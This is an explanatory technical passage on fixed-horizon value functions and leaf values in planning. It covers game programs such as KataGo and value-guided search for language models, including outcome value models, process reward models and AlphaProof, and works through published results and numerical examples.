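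In a second test, a neural network with a fixed horizon of H = 64 steps learned to land a simulated spacecraft. It improved more steadily over 30 runs than DQN, a standard Q-learning network with an unlimited horizon, and its results varied less. Without discounting, DQN diverged immediately. The fixed-horizon network stayed stable even though it shared its hidden layers among the horizons, which the stability argument doesn't cover. Predicting 64 quantities at once may also have helped it learn useful features, so the better landings aren't clear evidence for a shorter horizon.

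### Finding out when a reward will arrive

An ordinary value of 10 could mean one large reward soon or many small ones spread over years. Subtracting the values for two fixed horizons shows how much reward arrives between them. In the chain, the values of A for horizons 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 3 and 13. Starting from zero, the successive differences are the four rewards in order: 1, 0, 2 and 10. With discounting, V_h − V_(h−1) is γ^(h−1) times the expected reward at step h, and V_8 − V_5 is the expected discounted total for steps 6 to 8.

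Subtracting the seven-step value from the eight-step value gives the reward at step 8 only if both values assume the same policy. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 10 at step 8, the best seven-step total is 1 and the best eight-step total is 10. The difference is 9, which is not the reward at step 8 under either option, because the two totals come from different options.

Ruggeri and colleagues use these differences to explain a fixed policy's decisions, and call the method temporal policy decomposition. The critic can predict events as well as rewards. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, the difference between the critic's predictions for two neighbouring horizons is the probability that the event happens at the last step of the longer one.

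Their example is a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. Delivery earns a reward of 20, and an empty tank brings a penalty of 100. The critics predict 30 steps ahead.

- With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. There is some risk of an empty tank at step 10.
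- With 9 units, it will probably refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and reach the passenger only from step 18.

One unit of fuel therefore changes the whole plan, and a single value for each state would not show this. Judging by the predictions, a larger penalty in the reward for running out of fuel would encourage the taxi to refuel at 10 units too.

The predicted probabilities were typically within about 0.02 of the exact ones, but the largest errors averaged 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy would choose and 0.21 to 0.78 for the alternatives. An explanation of why the taxi did not take a different action could therefore be badly wrong in a few states. Training the critics took 5 million steps, ten times as many as training the policy.

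Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, get similar information by changing the agent's own critic to predict each of the next N rewards separately. An engineer could use either method to see how far ahead the rewards that contribute to a leaf value lie, as long as they fall within the critic's horizon.

### Fixed-horizon values at the leaves of a search

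A planner that searches d steps and adds an h-step value at each leaf counts rewards only from the next d + h steps. If the h-step values are exact and based on the best choices after the leaf, the planner's first action is the best one for that window. Searching one step and using exact (d + h − 1)-step values would work equally well. If h shrinks by one for each step added to the search, searching deeper only reduces the effect of errors, as it does with unlimited values. If h stays the same, searching deeper also lengthens the window.

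This matters when leaves lie at different depths, as they do in Monte Carlo tree search and in any search that extends some lines further than others. Suppose plan X earns 1.2 per step and has its leaf at depth 2, while plan Y earns 1 per step and has its leaf at depth 6. There is no discounting. X is better over any period, but a five-step value at both leaves gives Y the higher score:

| Plan | Leaf depth | Score with 5-step values | Steps counted | Score with a 10-step window | Leaf value used |
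|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 8.4 | 7 | 12 | Next 8 steps |
| Y | 6 | 11 | 11 | 10 | Next 4 steps |

The planner chooses Y only because it searched further along Y. If the rewards were negative, the planner would be biased towards the shallower leaf.

The remedy is to hold the total window H constant and use the (H − k)-step value at a leaf of depth k. A leaf at depth H therefore gets a value of zero. This rule is derived from the definitions rather than from experiments. By the Bellman equation for fixed horizons, the best (H − k)-step value of a leaf equals the best expected sum of the next reward and the (H − k − 1)-step value after it. Extending the search by one step therefore leaves the score unchanged when the values are exact. If every leaf uses the same h instead, the extension adds one more step of reward to the score, so the result depends on which leaves the search extended.

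A critic trained by the method of De Asis and colleagues already has all the values the rule needs, but a version that skips horizons lacks some of them. Deeper leaves also use the values for shorter horizons, which tend to be more accurate because fewer estimates separate them from V_0.

An ordinary value function with a discount doesn't need the rule, since it counts everything after the leaf at any depth.

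### A cutoff compared with a discount

A fixed horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps weights the future very differently from a discount factor of γ, though people often treat the two as equivalent. The slippery-maze experiment paired H = 16 with γ = 0.938. With no discounting inside the window, the fixed horizon gives each of the first 16 steps a weight of 1 and all later steps a weight of zero, while the discount gives 36% of its total weight to rewards after step 16. The discounted agents performed about equally well at all four discount factors, possibly because each factor still included much of the noisy later reward.

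A discount never reaches zero, so a large enough reward can outweigh any delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 100 has a weight of about 0.00003, so a reward of 100,000 still adds about 3 to the value. With a 50-step cutoff, a reward at step 100 adds nothing, whatever its size. In practice the difference can be small, because a discount such as MuZero's makes rewards a few minutes away too small to distinguish from the critic's errors.

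Inside the window, a planner without a discount gives later rewards more weight than a discounted planner does. A reward at the last step counts as much as one at the first, so the planner has no reason to hurry. Suppose it can collect a prize once, and the prize starts at 100 and grows by 1 with each step it waits. With a 20-step window, it plans to collect at step 20, for 119. But it replans after every step with a window that ends one step later, so it keeps postponing and never collects the prize. With γ = 0.9, it would take the 100 immediately, because waiting one step is worth only 0.9 × 101 = 90.9.

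If the task has a fixed deadline, a planner can avoid endless postponement by shortening the window as the deadline approaches. It can also apply a discount inside the window, which De Asis and colleagues recommend when early rewards should have priority. Their best spacecraft agent combined H = 64 with γ = 0.99.

### What the reward itself predicts

A fixed-horizon value does not count preparation whose benefits come after more than h steps, such as the stored energy that the battery controller with a one-day window ignored. This guarantees a short-sighted planner only if the rewards contain no forecast.

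Suppose a chess program receives a reward after each move equal to the change in its estimated chance of winning, W. Over h steps without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_h − W_(h−1)) = W_h − W₀

The program therefore maximises its chance of winning as estimated from the position h steps later. If W estimates the final result of the game, the value horizon is the whole game even when h is 1. The value horizon can also extend beyond h when a person rewards each action based on where it seems likely to lead.

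KataGo, an open-source Go program of AlphaZero's type, has predictions that look short-term but carry a forecast of this kind. Besides the final result, its network predicts an average of the values that its own search will report on later turns. According to the methods page in KataGo's documentation, the target is

(1 − λ) × [ v₀ + λ v₁ + λ² v₂ + … ]

where v_k is the search value k turns later. Three settings of λ put the average roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns ahead on a full-size board. For the shortest, λ is about 5/6, so the first six values have about two-thirds of the weight. This is a gradual fade instead of a cutoff, and each v_k already estimates how the game will end. The six-turn prediction is therefore a forecast of what the program will soon think of its chances, and not of what it will gain within six turns.

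The main value output still predicts the final result. The short-term predictions help train the network by giving it less noisy feedback than a single win or loss many moves later. The developers report slightly faster learning and slightly better predictions of the final result, though their later check in 2022 was only partial.

The network also estimates how far its six-turn prediction will be from the later search values. KataGo's search gives less weight to leaves where this expected error is large. The expected error is low in calm positions and rises during unresolved fights. Together with a change in how the search divides its effort between moves, this weighting made the program about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, or about 50 Elo stronger than that release with its best settings.

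A third use is to train an extra policy output, giving most weight to positions in which the player to move did surprisingly well over the next few turns. Searching with this "optimistic" policy gained roughly 40 to 90 Elo. The developers don't know exactly why, but one guess is that it reduces the horizon effect, because players rarely make pointless delaying moves just before doing surprisingly well. As of June 2023 they had kept it out of self-play, because they did not know what would happen if the program trained on games that the bias had shaped.

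## Language-model search guided by predicted final success

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks tokens partly at random, so it can produce many different answers to the same question, and a program can search through them much as a chess program searches through moves. The state is the question plus the answer so far. An action adds the next piece of text, such as a line of working or a block of several thousand tokens, and a leaf is an unfinished answer. The simulation is exact because adding text to an answer has only one possible result.

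These searches are usually shallow. The program has the model write several alternative next steps, scores the resulting partial answers, keeps the best and repeats. This is beam search when the program keeps several partial answers at a time.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, reward a finished answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. As in chess, no reward comes before the end, so the choice between partial answers depends entirely on their leaf values. The expected return from a partial answer is therefore the probability that the finished answer will be correct. An outcome value model is a critic that estimates this probability.

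One test problem is the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The step 4 − 3 = 1 is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make anything larger than 4, so its exact value is 0. The step 1 × 2 = 2 leaves 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24, so it has a higher value. A scorer that checks only whether each step is correct would accept both.

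### How right-or-wrong labels become a probability

To train the critic, Yu and colleagues have a language model write many complete answers to each training question. They label each answer 1 or 0 and attach that label to every prefix of the answer, as AlphaZero's training attaches the result of a game to every position. In both cases, minimising the squared error pulls each value towards the average label.

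Suppose ten of the sampled answers begin with the same prefix, and seven of them end correctly. If the critic gives the prefix a value of v, its total squared error is

7(1 − v)² + 3v²

The slope of this expression is 20v − 14, which is zero at v = 0.7. The error there is 2.1, compared with 2.5 at v = 0.5 and 3 at v = 1. The best value is therefore the share of correct answers. Yu and colleagues prove the same for any prefix x:

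v(x) = (correct answers that begin with x) / (all answers that begin with x)

With enough samples, this share approaches the probability of success. With ten samples and a true probability of 0.7, it is typically off by about 0.14. The proof assumes that the critic has enough samples of each prefix and can fit each prefix's value separately. In long answers, however, most prefixes occur only once in the training data, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

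Yu and colleagues tested the method on the Game of 24 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that language models with 7 billion parameters solved. In the rows for finished answers, an outcome-trained scorer chose among complete answers. In the search rows, an outcome value model also chose which partial answers to continue.

| Method | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
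|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.0 | 58.4 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 11.7 | 72.6 |
| Best-scoring of 20 finished answers | 65.3 | 81.8 |
| Search with 20 candidates per step | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| Best-scoring of 100 finished answers | 95.3 | 84.7 |
| Search with 100 candidates per step | 98.3 | 84.7 |

Most of the improvement came from having a scorer at all. Searching helped most in the Game of 24 with few candidates, where one bad early step can make the problem unsolvable. It made little difference on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues also report the best of several beam sizes, which slightly inflates the search results. Still, the critic's guidance raised the share of correct answers among the final candidates in the Game of 24 from about 10% to about 80%.

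### The probability belongs to one model

A value of 0.7 for a partial answer means the model that wrote the training answers succeeds seven times in ten when it continues from there. A stronger model might succeed nine times in ten from the same partial answer. The value therefore depends on what chooses the remaining actions, just as a leaf value in rollout depends on the base policy.

In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) study programs that mostly write code, one line per action. They define the value of unfinished code as its expected final reward if a fixed language model completes it, and they pair each critic with the language model that generated its training data.

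A mismatch can arise even when the same model writes the answers, because the search also affects later steps. Suppose every next step after partial answer A has a value of 0.6, while half of the possible next steps after partial answer B lead to certain success and half to certain failure. The model alone succeeds 60% of the time from A and 50% from B, so exact values favour A. But if the search samples two next steps from B and keeps the better one, it fails only when both are bad, so B's chance of success rises to 75% while A's stays at 60%.

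A critic trained on unguided answers can't account for this. AlphaZero largely avoids the problem because it trains on games played using its own search.

### Labels from sampled completions

Researchers can also label a prefix by having the model finish the answer from that point several times. If seven of ten completions are correct, the prefix gets a label of 0.7. A critic trained on these labels learns the same probability as one trained by copying a single final label to every prefix, but the averaging happens before training instead of during it.

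These labels are less noisy but take more computation. An answer with 20 steps needs 200 completions if each step gets ten, while the simpler method needs only the original answer. Math-Shepherd, a well-known version of the completion method, samples completions from every step of a mathematical solution. Zhoubian and colleagues show that its labels are a special case of their value, with a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the known one.

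They also point out that Math-Shepherd treats the label as a measure of the latest step, although the label describes the whole partial answer. A correct step that follows an uncorrected mistake still has a low value. The term "process reward model" adds to the confusion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such a model may predict either a step's contribution to the final answer or whether the step is correct.

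### Value-guided search in competition mathematics

Reasoning models write long reasoning before they answer, often with hundreds of line breaks and no clear division into steps. Labelling every line with sampled completions would take a lot of compute, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut the responses at random places instead in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

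For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 answers from four sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model. They cut each answer at four random places and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish it. This gave 56 labelled completions per problem, or 2.5 million in all. The beginnings came from several models for variety, but the smallest model wrote every ending, so the labels all refer to that model's chance of success.

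The critic also has 1.5 billion parameters. It predicts whether the completed answer will be correct, incorrect or cut off at the limit of 16,384 tokens, and its value is the probability of "correct". Its training loss is not squared error, but predicting the true probability still minimizes the average loss.

During the search, the program writes two blocks of 4,096 tokens for each partial answer and uses the critic's values to decide which half of the results to keep. An answer has at most four blocks, so after the first one the critic is predicting an outcome up to 12,288 tokens away, although the search has looked only one block ahead.

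When the answers are complete, the program takes a weighted majority vote, in which each answer counts in proportion to its value. For example, if three answers are 12, with values of 0.2 each, and two are 15, with values of 0.8 each, the weighted vote picks 15, although an ordinary vote would pick 12.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from four American high-school competitions. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 19.4% of them with a single answer. With 256 answers per problem, an ordinary majority vote solved 39.7%, a weighted vote 43.2% and value-guided search 45.7%. Best-of-N, which picks the single answer with the highest value, did worse than a weighted vote at every budget.

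So more than half of the six-point gain over ordinary voting came from weighting the finished answers. Guiding the writing added the other 2.5 points, which is not large compared with the variation between runs of 1 to 1.4 points for each method. A separate test gives better evidence that the guidance helped. When the program chose blocks at random but kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower across the budgets tested.

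The same critic was less useful with larger models:

| Model writing the answers | Answers per problem | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

With the largest model, the search scored 59.6% on one of the four competitions, below the 67.0% from majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's writing was too different from the critic's training data. The number of answers also changed from row to row, so model size may not explain the whole trend. Math-Shepherd's critic had a similar difficulty with the smallest model's long answers. Guided search with that critic reached 41.6% and a weighted vote reached 41.2%, little better than an ordinary vote.

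The critic can also miss a serious error in fluent writing. In one problem, a partial answer began with a misreading of the question and then solved the wrong equation. The critic gave it 0.337, more than it gave some less subtle failures, though it gave 0.999 to the alternative based on the correct reading.

### Block size and computing cost

Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one competition. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at every budget they tested, and shorter blocks did worse even though they let the critic intervene more often.

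One likely reason is that short blocks differ too little. If the critic's values are exact, the value of a partial answer is the average of the values after each possible next block, weighted by how often the model writes that block. Suppose a partial answer has a value of 0.5, and the next block is equally likely to bring it to 0.3 or 0.7. Keeping the better of two samples raises the expected value to 0.6. If the next block can only bring it to 0.49 or 0.51, the same choice raises it to 0.505, and a small error in the critic can easily reverse the ranking. Choosing more often also gives the search more chances to pick a block whose value the critic overestimates.

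Guided answers averaged 11,219 tokens, about 12% fewer than the unguided average of 12,793. Up to half of the unguided answers hit the length limit. The critic's training counts a cut-off answer as a failure, which would tend to lower the values it assigns to rambling reasoning.

According to Wang and colleagues, the critic needs only 0.024% as much computation as the smallest model that generates the answers. However, they count one token for each of the critic's four evaluations. The critic also has to process the text, and processing a token takes about as many operations as generating one with a model of the same size. With those tokens included, the critic roughly doubles the computation for the smallest model and adds about a tenth for the largest. The added delay is much smaller because a computer can process all the tokens of a finished block at once.

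### Search agents that look one step ahead

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) applied value-guided search to agents that answer questions by searching a document collection. In one test, BrowseComp-Plus, the agent must find a single person, place or thing that satisfies several conditions, using evidence scattered across about 100,000 documents. The agent may take 200 steps to answer. At each step it writes a query, a summary of its progress or a final answer.

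The critic is a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the agent's own attempts. Everything the agent wrote in an attempt was labeled with that attempt's final success or failure. At each step, the agent writes two candidates and continues with the higher-valued one. The search depth is therefore one step, but the value of a first query is a forecast of whether the whole investigation will succeed.

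A single unguided attempt answered 59.6% of the questions correctly. With 17 guided attempts and a weighted vote, the score rose to 70.4%. Ordinary voting and best-of-N did worse than the weighted vote on the guided attempts. The reported increase of 10.8 points combines the effects of guidance and voting, so it doesn't measure how much the critic helped at individual steps.

*KARL* also describes a method without a critic, in which the agent makes several independent attempts, reads all the answers and writes a final one. A related version of the agent scored 69.5% this way with 20 attempts, which is about two of the 230 test questions below the guided method's 70.4%. The guided method writes two candidates at every step, so its 17 attempts require more writing than 20 unguided attempts of the same length. Its advantage on this test is therefore doubtful. The method without a critic also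 works for reports and other open-ended answers, which a program can't easily group for a vote.

### AlphaProof counts the steps that remain

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step exactly. A state lists the known facts and the goals still to be proved. An action is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of the proof. Lean rejects invalid tactics, so the search needs a leaf value mainly to judge which valid steps lead towards a complete proof.

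In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give AlphaProof a reward of −1 for each tactic. Without subgoals, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of tactics needed to finish the proof, so a state 40 tactics from the end has a value of −40. The leaf value covers the rest of the proof, however far the search has gone.

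AlphaProof's critic assigns a higher value to shorter proofs, and a tactic that makes no progress loses a point. A critic that predicts only the outcome, like AlphaZero's, would assign the same value to two certain successes whatever their length.

The search converts the value V to a score between 0 and 1:

score = γ^(−V − 1)

In the paper's supplement, Hubert and colleagues set γ at 0.99. A state one tactic from the end scores 1, a state ten tactics away scores 0.91, and a state 100 tactics away scores 0.37. The discount changes only the scale on which the search compares states, and the critic still estimates an undiscounted count of tactics.

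The count doesn't include the risk of failure, because AlphaProof discards its failed attempts. It trains only on complete proofs and disproofs, with 90% of the examples from its own searches and 10% from proofs written by people. Suppose 10% of attempts from state C succeed, and those need five more tactics, while attempts from state D always succeed but need 12. A critic that learned exactly from the successful attempts would value C at −5 and D at −12. The search would then score C at 0.96 and D at 0.90, although D is much more likely to succeed.

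AlphaProof can recover from this kind of mistake. It keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a tactic before it has a complete proof, so it can return to D after wasting time on C. A beam search through written answers can't return to a partial answer it has discarded.

### When a step splits the goal

Some tactics divide a goal into subgoals that must all be proved. To prove "P and Q", for example, the program can prove P and Q separately. Hubert and colleagues give the combined state the lowest value among its subgoals, which is the value of the longest branch. If P needs three more tactics and Q needs eight, the state has a value of −8. Adding the two values would give −11, which counts all the remaining tactics.

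The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the program can split a goal into parts that need five and six tactics, or into parts that need one and eight. Under the lowest-value rule, the first split scores −6 and the second −8, so the program chooses the first. If it added the values of the parts instead, the scores would be −11 and −9, and it would choose the second. Hubert and colleagues chose the lowest-value rule because it encourages splits of balanced difficulty. AlphaProof therefore favours proofs whose longest branch is short, and these may not have the fewest tactics overall.

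A critic that predicted the probability of success would need a different rule for combining subgoals. If the chances of proving two independent subgoals were 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of proving both would be their product, 0.45.

The search favours the alternative tactic with the highest score, because only one tactic has to succeed. But it favours the subgoal with the lowest score, since the proof fails if the hardest subgoal can't be proved.

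At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training on variations of each. On a larger collection of past Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training also reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of these problems with 300 search passes, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more passes. Both the critic and the network's choice of tactics improved, so these results don't measure the effect of the leaf value alone.

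### A critic that only ranks proof states

Another theorem prover, *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, compares searches with and without a critic more directly. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with a best-first search, which continues from the state whose preceding tactics had the highest average log-probability under the language model. This score measures how typical the proof looks so far and doesn't explicitly forecast what remains.

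They then trained a critic on pairs of states. In some pairs, both states came from the same successful proof, and the critic learned to score the later one higher. In others, it learned to score a state on the successful path above an alternative that had not led to a proof. These pairs are less reliable, because the search may have failed to find a proof that exists from the alternative. The order of the scores should reflect progress towards a complete proof, but the scores are not probabilities or counts of remaining tactics.

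Proofs found with the critic averaged 4.44 in length, compared with 1.66 for best-first search. The critic probably helped the program continue along promising lines that best-first search abandoned. It is unlikely to have made the search prefer long proofs, because its training favours states near the end of a proof. The two averages may cover different sets of solved problems, so they don't measure how much longer proofs of the same problem became.

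The critic also increased the number of problems solved on MiniF2F, a collection of formal problems mostly from high-school competitions. With 256 attempts per problem, best-first search solved 59.4% of the test problems, and the program solved 65.9% when Wu and colleagues used the critic in half of the attempts. More attempts with best-first search would probably not have closed the gap, since going from 64 to 256 had raised its score by only 0.2 points. Some of the gain may come from combining two searches that can find different proofs, rather than from the critic being better on every problem.

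## Language-model search guided by step-by-step judgments

Many language-model searches score partial answers with a process reward model. Some of these models estimate whether the steps so far are correct, and others estimate whether the answer is likely to succeed from that point. The two kinds can rank the same partial answers differently.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Suppose two numbers add up to 10 and have a product of 21, and the question asks for the sum of their squares. One partial solution goes like this:

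1. x + y = 10, so y = 10 − x.
2. Substituting this into x + y = 10 gives x + (10 − x) = 10.
3. This simplifies to 10 = 10.

Every line is valid, but substituting an equation into itself can't produce anything new. Another partial solution squares the sum to get x² + 2xy + y² = 100, and only has to subtract 2 × 21 to reach the answer, 58. Both get a perfect correctness score. A good estimate of the chance of success is clearly higher for the second, but still above zero for the first, because the language model may notice that its reasoning is circular and start again.

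As Liu and colleagues put it, a logically correct step doesn't necessarily have a higher probability of leading to a correct answer. Modern reasoning models also often find and repair their own mistakes, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, so a partial answer with a fresh error can have a low correctness score but a good chance of success.

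A program can score a partial solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule, which can favour trivial steps. If the scorer assigns a 99% probability to each of the three lines in the circular solution, the product is 0.97. Three harder but useful lines at 95% each have a product of 0.86, so a search that keeps the higher-scoring solution will keep the circular one.

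### How far ahead a correctness score reaches

Suppose an approach is sure to fail at step eight, and the program looks one step ahead. An exact correctness score stays perfect for the first seven steps, so it doesn't count against the approach until the search simulates the eighth. The value horizon is then little more than the search depth, as in a chess program that detects checkmate but scores every other leaf as zero.

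Real correctness scores do carry some information about the final outcome, because a partial answer with an unrepaired error usually ends wrong. But they can't rank two valid partial solutions by how likely they are to end correctly. This limitation disappears when the answer is complete, because there is nothing left to predict.

### Where the labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions that people checked step by step for OpenAI. The annotators stopped at the first error, so the data include little of what happens after a mistake. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers now have a language model judge the steps instead, as Chen and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.

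A third source of labels is the method described earlier, in which a model completes the answer several times from each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares all three sources on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, 264,000 examples, followed by labels from a model judge and then labels from sampled completions. But the test puts completions at a disadvantage, because they measure the chance of success rather than whether a step contains an error.

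A model judge can also score the leaves directly during a search, after writing out an assessment. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a beam search in which a judge reasons in text about four candidate next steps for each partial answer. In a separate procedure, the judge rechecks its own assessment up to three times. Liu and colleagues note that such judges can give more detailed feedback but usually take longer.

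A judge's score can estimate either of the two quantities. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels derived from verified final answers. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) trains one on final outcomes alone and finds that it can still guide a beam search.

The term "process reward model" is used both for models that predict the final outcome and for models that judge whether a step is correct, so a reader has to check a published model's training labels to find out how far ahead it looks. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its process reward as the probability that the final answer will be correct, so its model is effectively an outcome value model. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also uses a conditional probability of reaching the correct answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for step correctness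 and notes in a footnote that others use it for value functions.

### Scoring the change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Their beam search multiplies this progress by a weight α and adds it to the chance of success. The table shows the effect for three candidate steps, with invented numbers and α = 1. Steps A1 and A2 continue the same partial answer, and B1 continues another.

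| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.70 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.65 |

If the search keeps the two candidates with the highest chance of success, it keeps A1 and A2, even though A2 made things worse. The combined score keeps A1 and B1, so the search continues with two different approaches. A2 would still be more likely to succeed than B1 if the program had to finish one answer without further guidance. The reason to keep B1 is that the search will also choose among later steps, and choosing helps more where those steps differ widely.

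Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance of success of a separate solver, called the prover. If the prover is too weak, that chance is near zero before and after most steps. If it is too strong, it succeeds from almost anywhere, and a step that restates the question looks as good as a useful one. When they used a strong prover's success probabilities as training rewards, the trained models only rephrased the question.

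For searches they mostly used a prover that takes the best of four answers from the original model. If each answer succeeds with probability q, the prover's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. A step that raises q from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's chance from 0.19 to 0.34, which is easier to detect than the change in q. With 32 answers, a step that raises q from 0.3 to 0.5 barely changes the prover's chance, which is above 0.999 either way.

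In tests on competition mathematics with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, this search was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome-trained scorer to choose among finished answers. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it was about eight times as compute-efficient as a beam search that used the chance of success alone. Both parts of the score are based on predictions of later success, so these results support measuring progress but don't test correctness scores.

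### Both kinds of score in the same search

Gan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model wrote solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The search kept four partial answers and tried 4, 8 or 12 next steps from each. The scorers had 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the average accuracy when each scorer instead chose among 8 to 128 finished answers.

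| Scorer | 4 next steps | 8 next steps | 12 next steps | Finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 76.0% |
| Final outcomes | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Both, combined | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 78.3% |

In the finished-answer test, a single answer with no scorer was correct 65.8% of the time. The scorer trained on human step labels greatly improved on this when choosing among complete answers, but the searches it guided did worse than no search, if the generation settings were comparable. The outcome-trained scorer beat the step-label scorer by only 1.9 points on finished answers, but by 13.5 points in the widest search. This is the pattern to expect if correctness scores are accurate for finished work but don't measure how likely a leaf is to lead to a correct answer.

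But the two scorers learned from different collections of solutions, so some of the gap may come from the data. A second comparison, which used the combined method's own design, has the same limitation. Averaged over MATH500 and questions from China's university entrance examination, searches reached 59.7% after training on step labels alone and 69.5% after training on outcomes alone. On ProcessBench, training on step labels scored higher, at 58.3% compared with 56.2% for outcomes.

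The combined method estimates the probability that a solution contains no unresolved error. For each new step, it predicts a "break" probability b, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a "repair" probability r, that it fixes a faulty one. If the solution was valid with probability p before the step, the new probability is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.9, b = 0.1 and r = 0.3, this is 0.84. Human labels train the probability at individual steps, and the outcome trains it at the end. Because each probability depends on the earlier ones, the outcome also affects the predictions for earlier steps. When Gan and colleagues blocked that influence, search accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The score is formally a judgment of the solution so far, but because of how it is trained, it can also reflect which steps tend to end in failure.

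Chen and colleagues tested a simpler combination. Their scorer has one output for correctness and another for the chance of success, and it adds them with an adjustable weight. The idea comes from A*, a classic method for finding short routes, which adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. These are the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters and a total of 100 samples per search, averaged over three runs:

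| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Entrance examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | 91.2% | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Step correctness | 88.4% | 60.7% | 48.3% |
| Correctness and success | 91.7% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

Here the correctness scorer was slightly better than the outcome-trained one on the two harder sets and worse only on GSM8K, the school-level word problems. The correctness scorer's labels came from a much larger judge model, so they may have been unusually good. The outcome-trained scorer learned to rate whole solutions, so it may have been poorly prepared to rate partial ones. Chen and colleagues report the best of several beam sizes for each entry, which raises the reported results for all three.

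On GSM8K, ranking 128 finished answers by their correctness scores gave 92.7%, 4.3 points better than the search guided by the same scores. For the outcome-trained scorer, the difference was only 0.8 points. Two other language models showed the same pattern on GSM8K. On MATH-500, only the smallest of the three models showed it clearly, and there the correctness scorer did only 0.7 points better on finished answers than in the search. Together, the two papers give good evidence for combining the scores and weaker evidence about which is better alone.

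### Small errors in long answers

Even a forward-looking critic can fail when a program consults it thousands of times. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a program that draws each next token with a probability proportional to

(the language model's probability for the token) × (the critic's value after the token)

With exact values, the program produces only correct answers, in the same proportions as if the language model wrote freely and someone discarded its wrong answers. The aim is therefore a representative sample of correct answers, which is harder to get than a single correct answer.

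In one of their examples, the language model writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no *c*. If the critic's values are exact except for being 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the program chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters this adds about two extra *a*'s, which is less than the usual random variation of five. Over 10,000 letters it adds 238, when the usual variation is 50, so the program's answers hardly overlap with the ones it should produce. The answers are still correct, because they contain no *c*, but they are biased towards *a*.

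In another example, the critic's values arrive one token late. They don't depend on the latest token, so guidance doesn't affect which token is chosen. One token later, the values do show whether that choice was good, but a program that can only move forward can't use this information.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the program delete its latest token. The weight for adding a token is the product above, and the weight for deleting one is the critic's value for the current partial answer. Suppose that value is 0.2, and two equally likely tokens lead to values of 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.15 and 0.05, so the program deletes with probability 0.2/0.4, or one half. If the critic's value for the current answer is too high, at 0.4, the probability rises to two thirds. The same overestimate also made the program more likely to reach that answer, and the two effects cancel in the long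 run.

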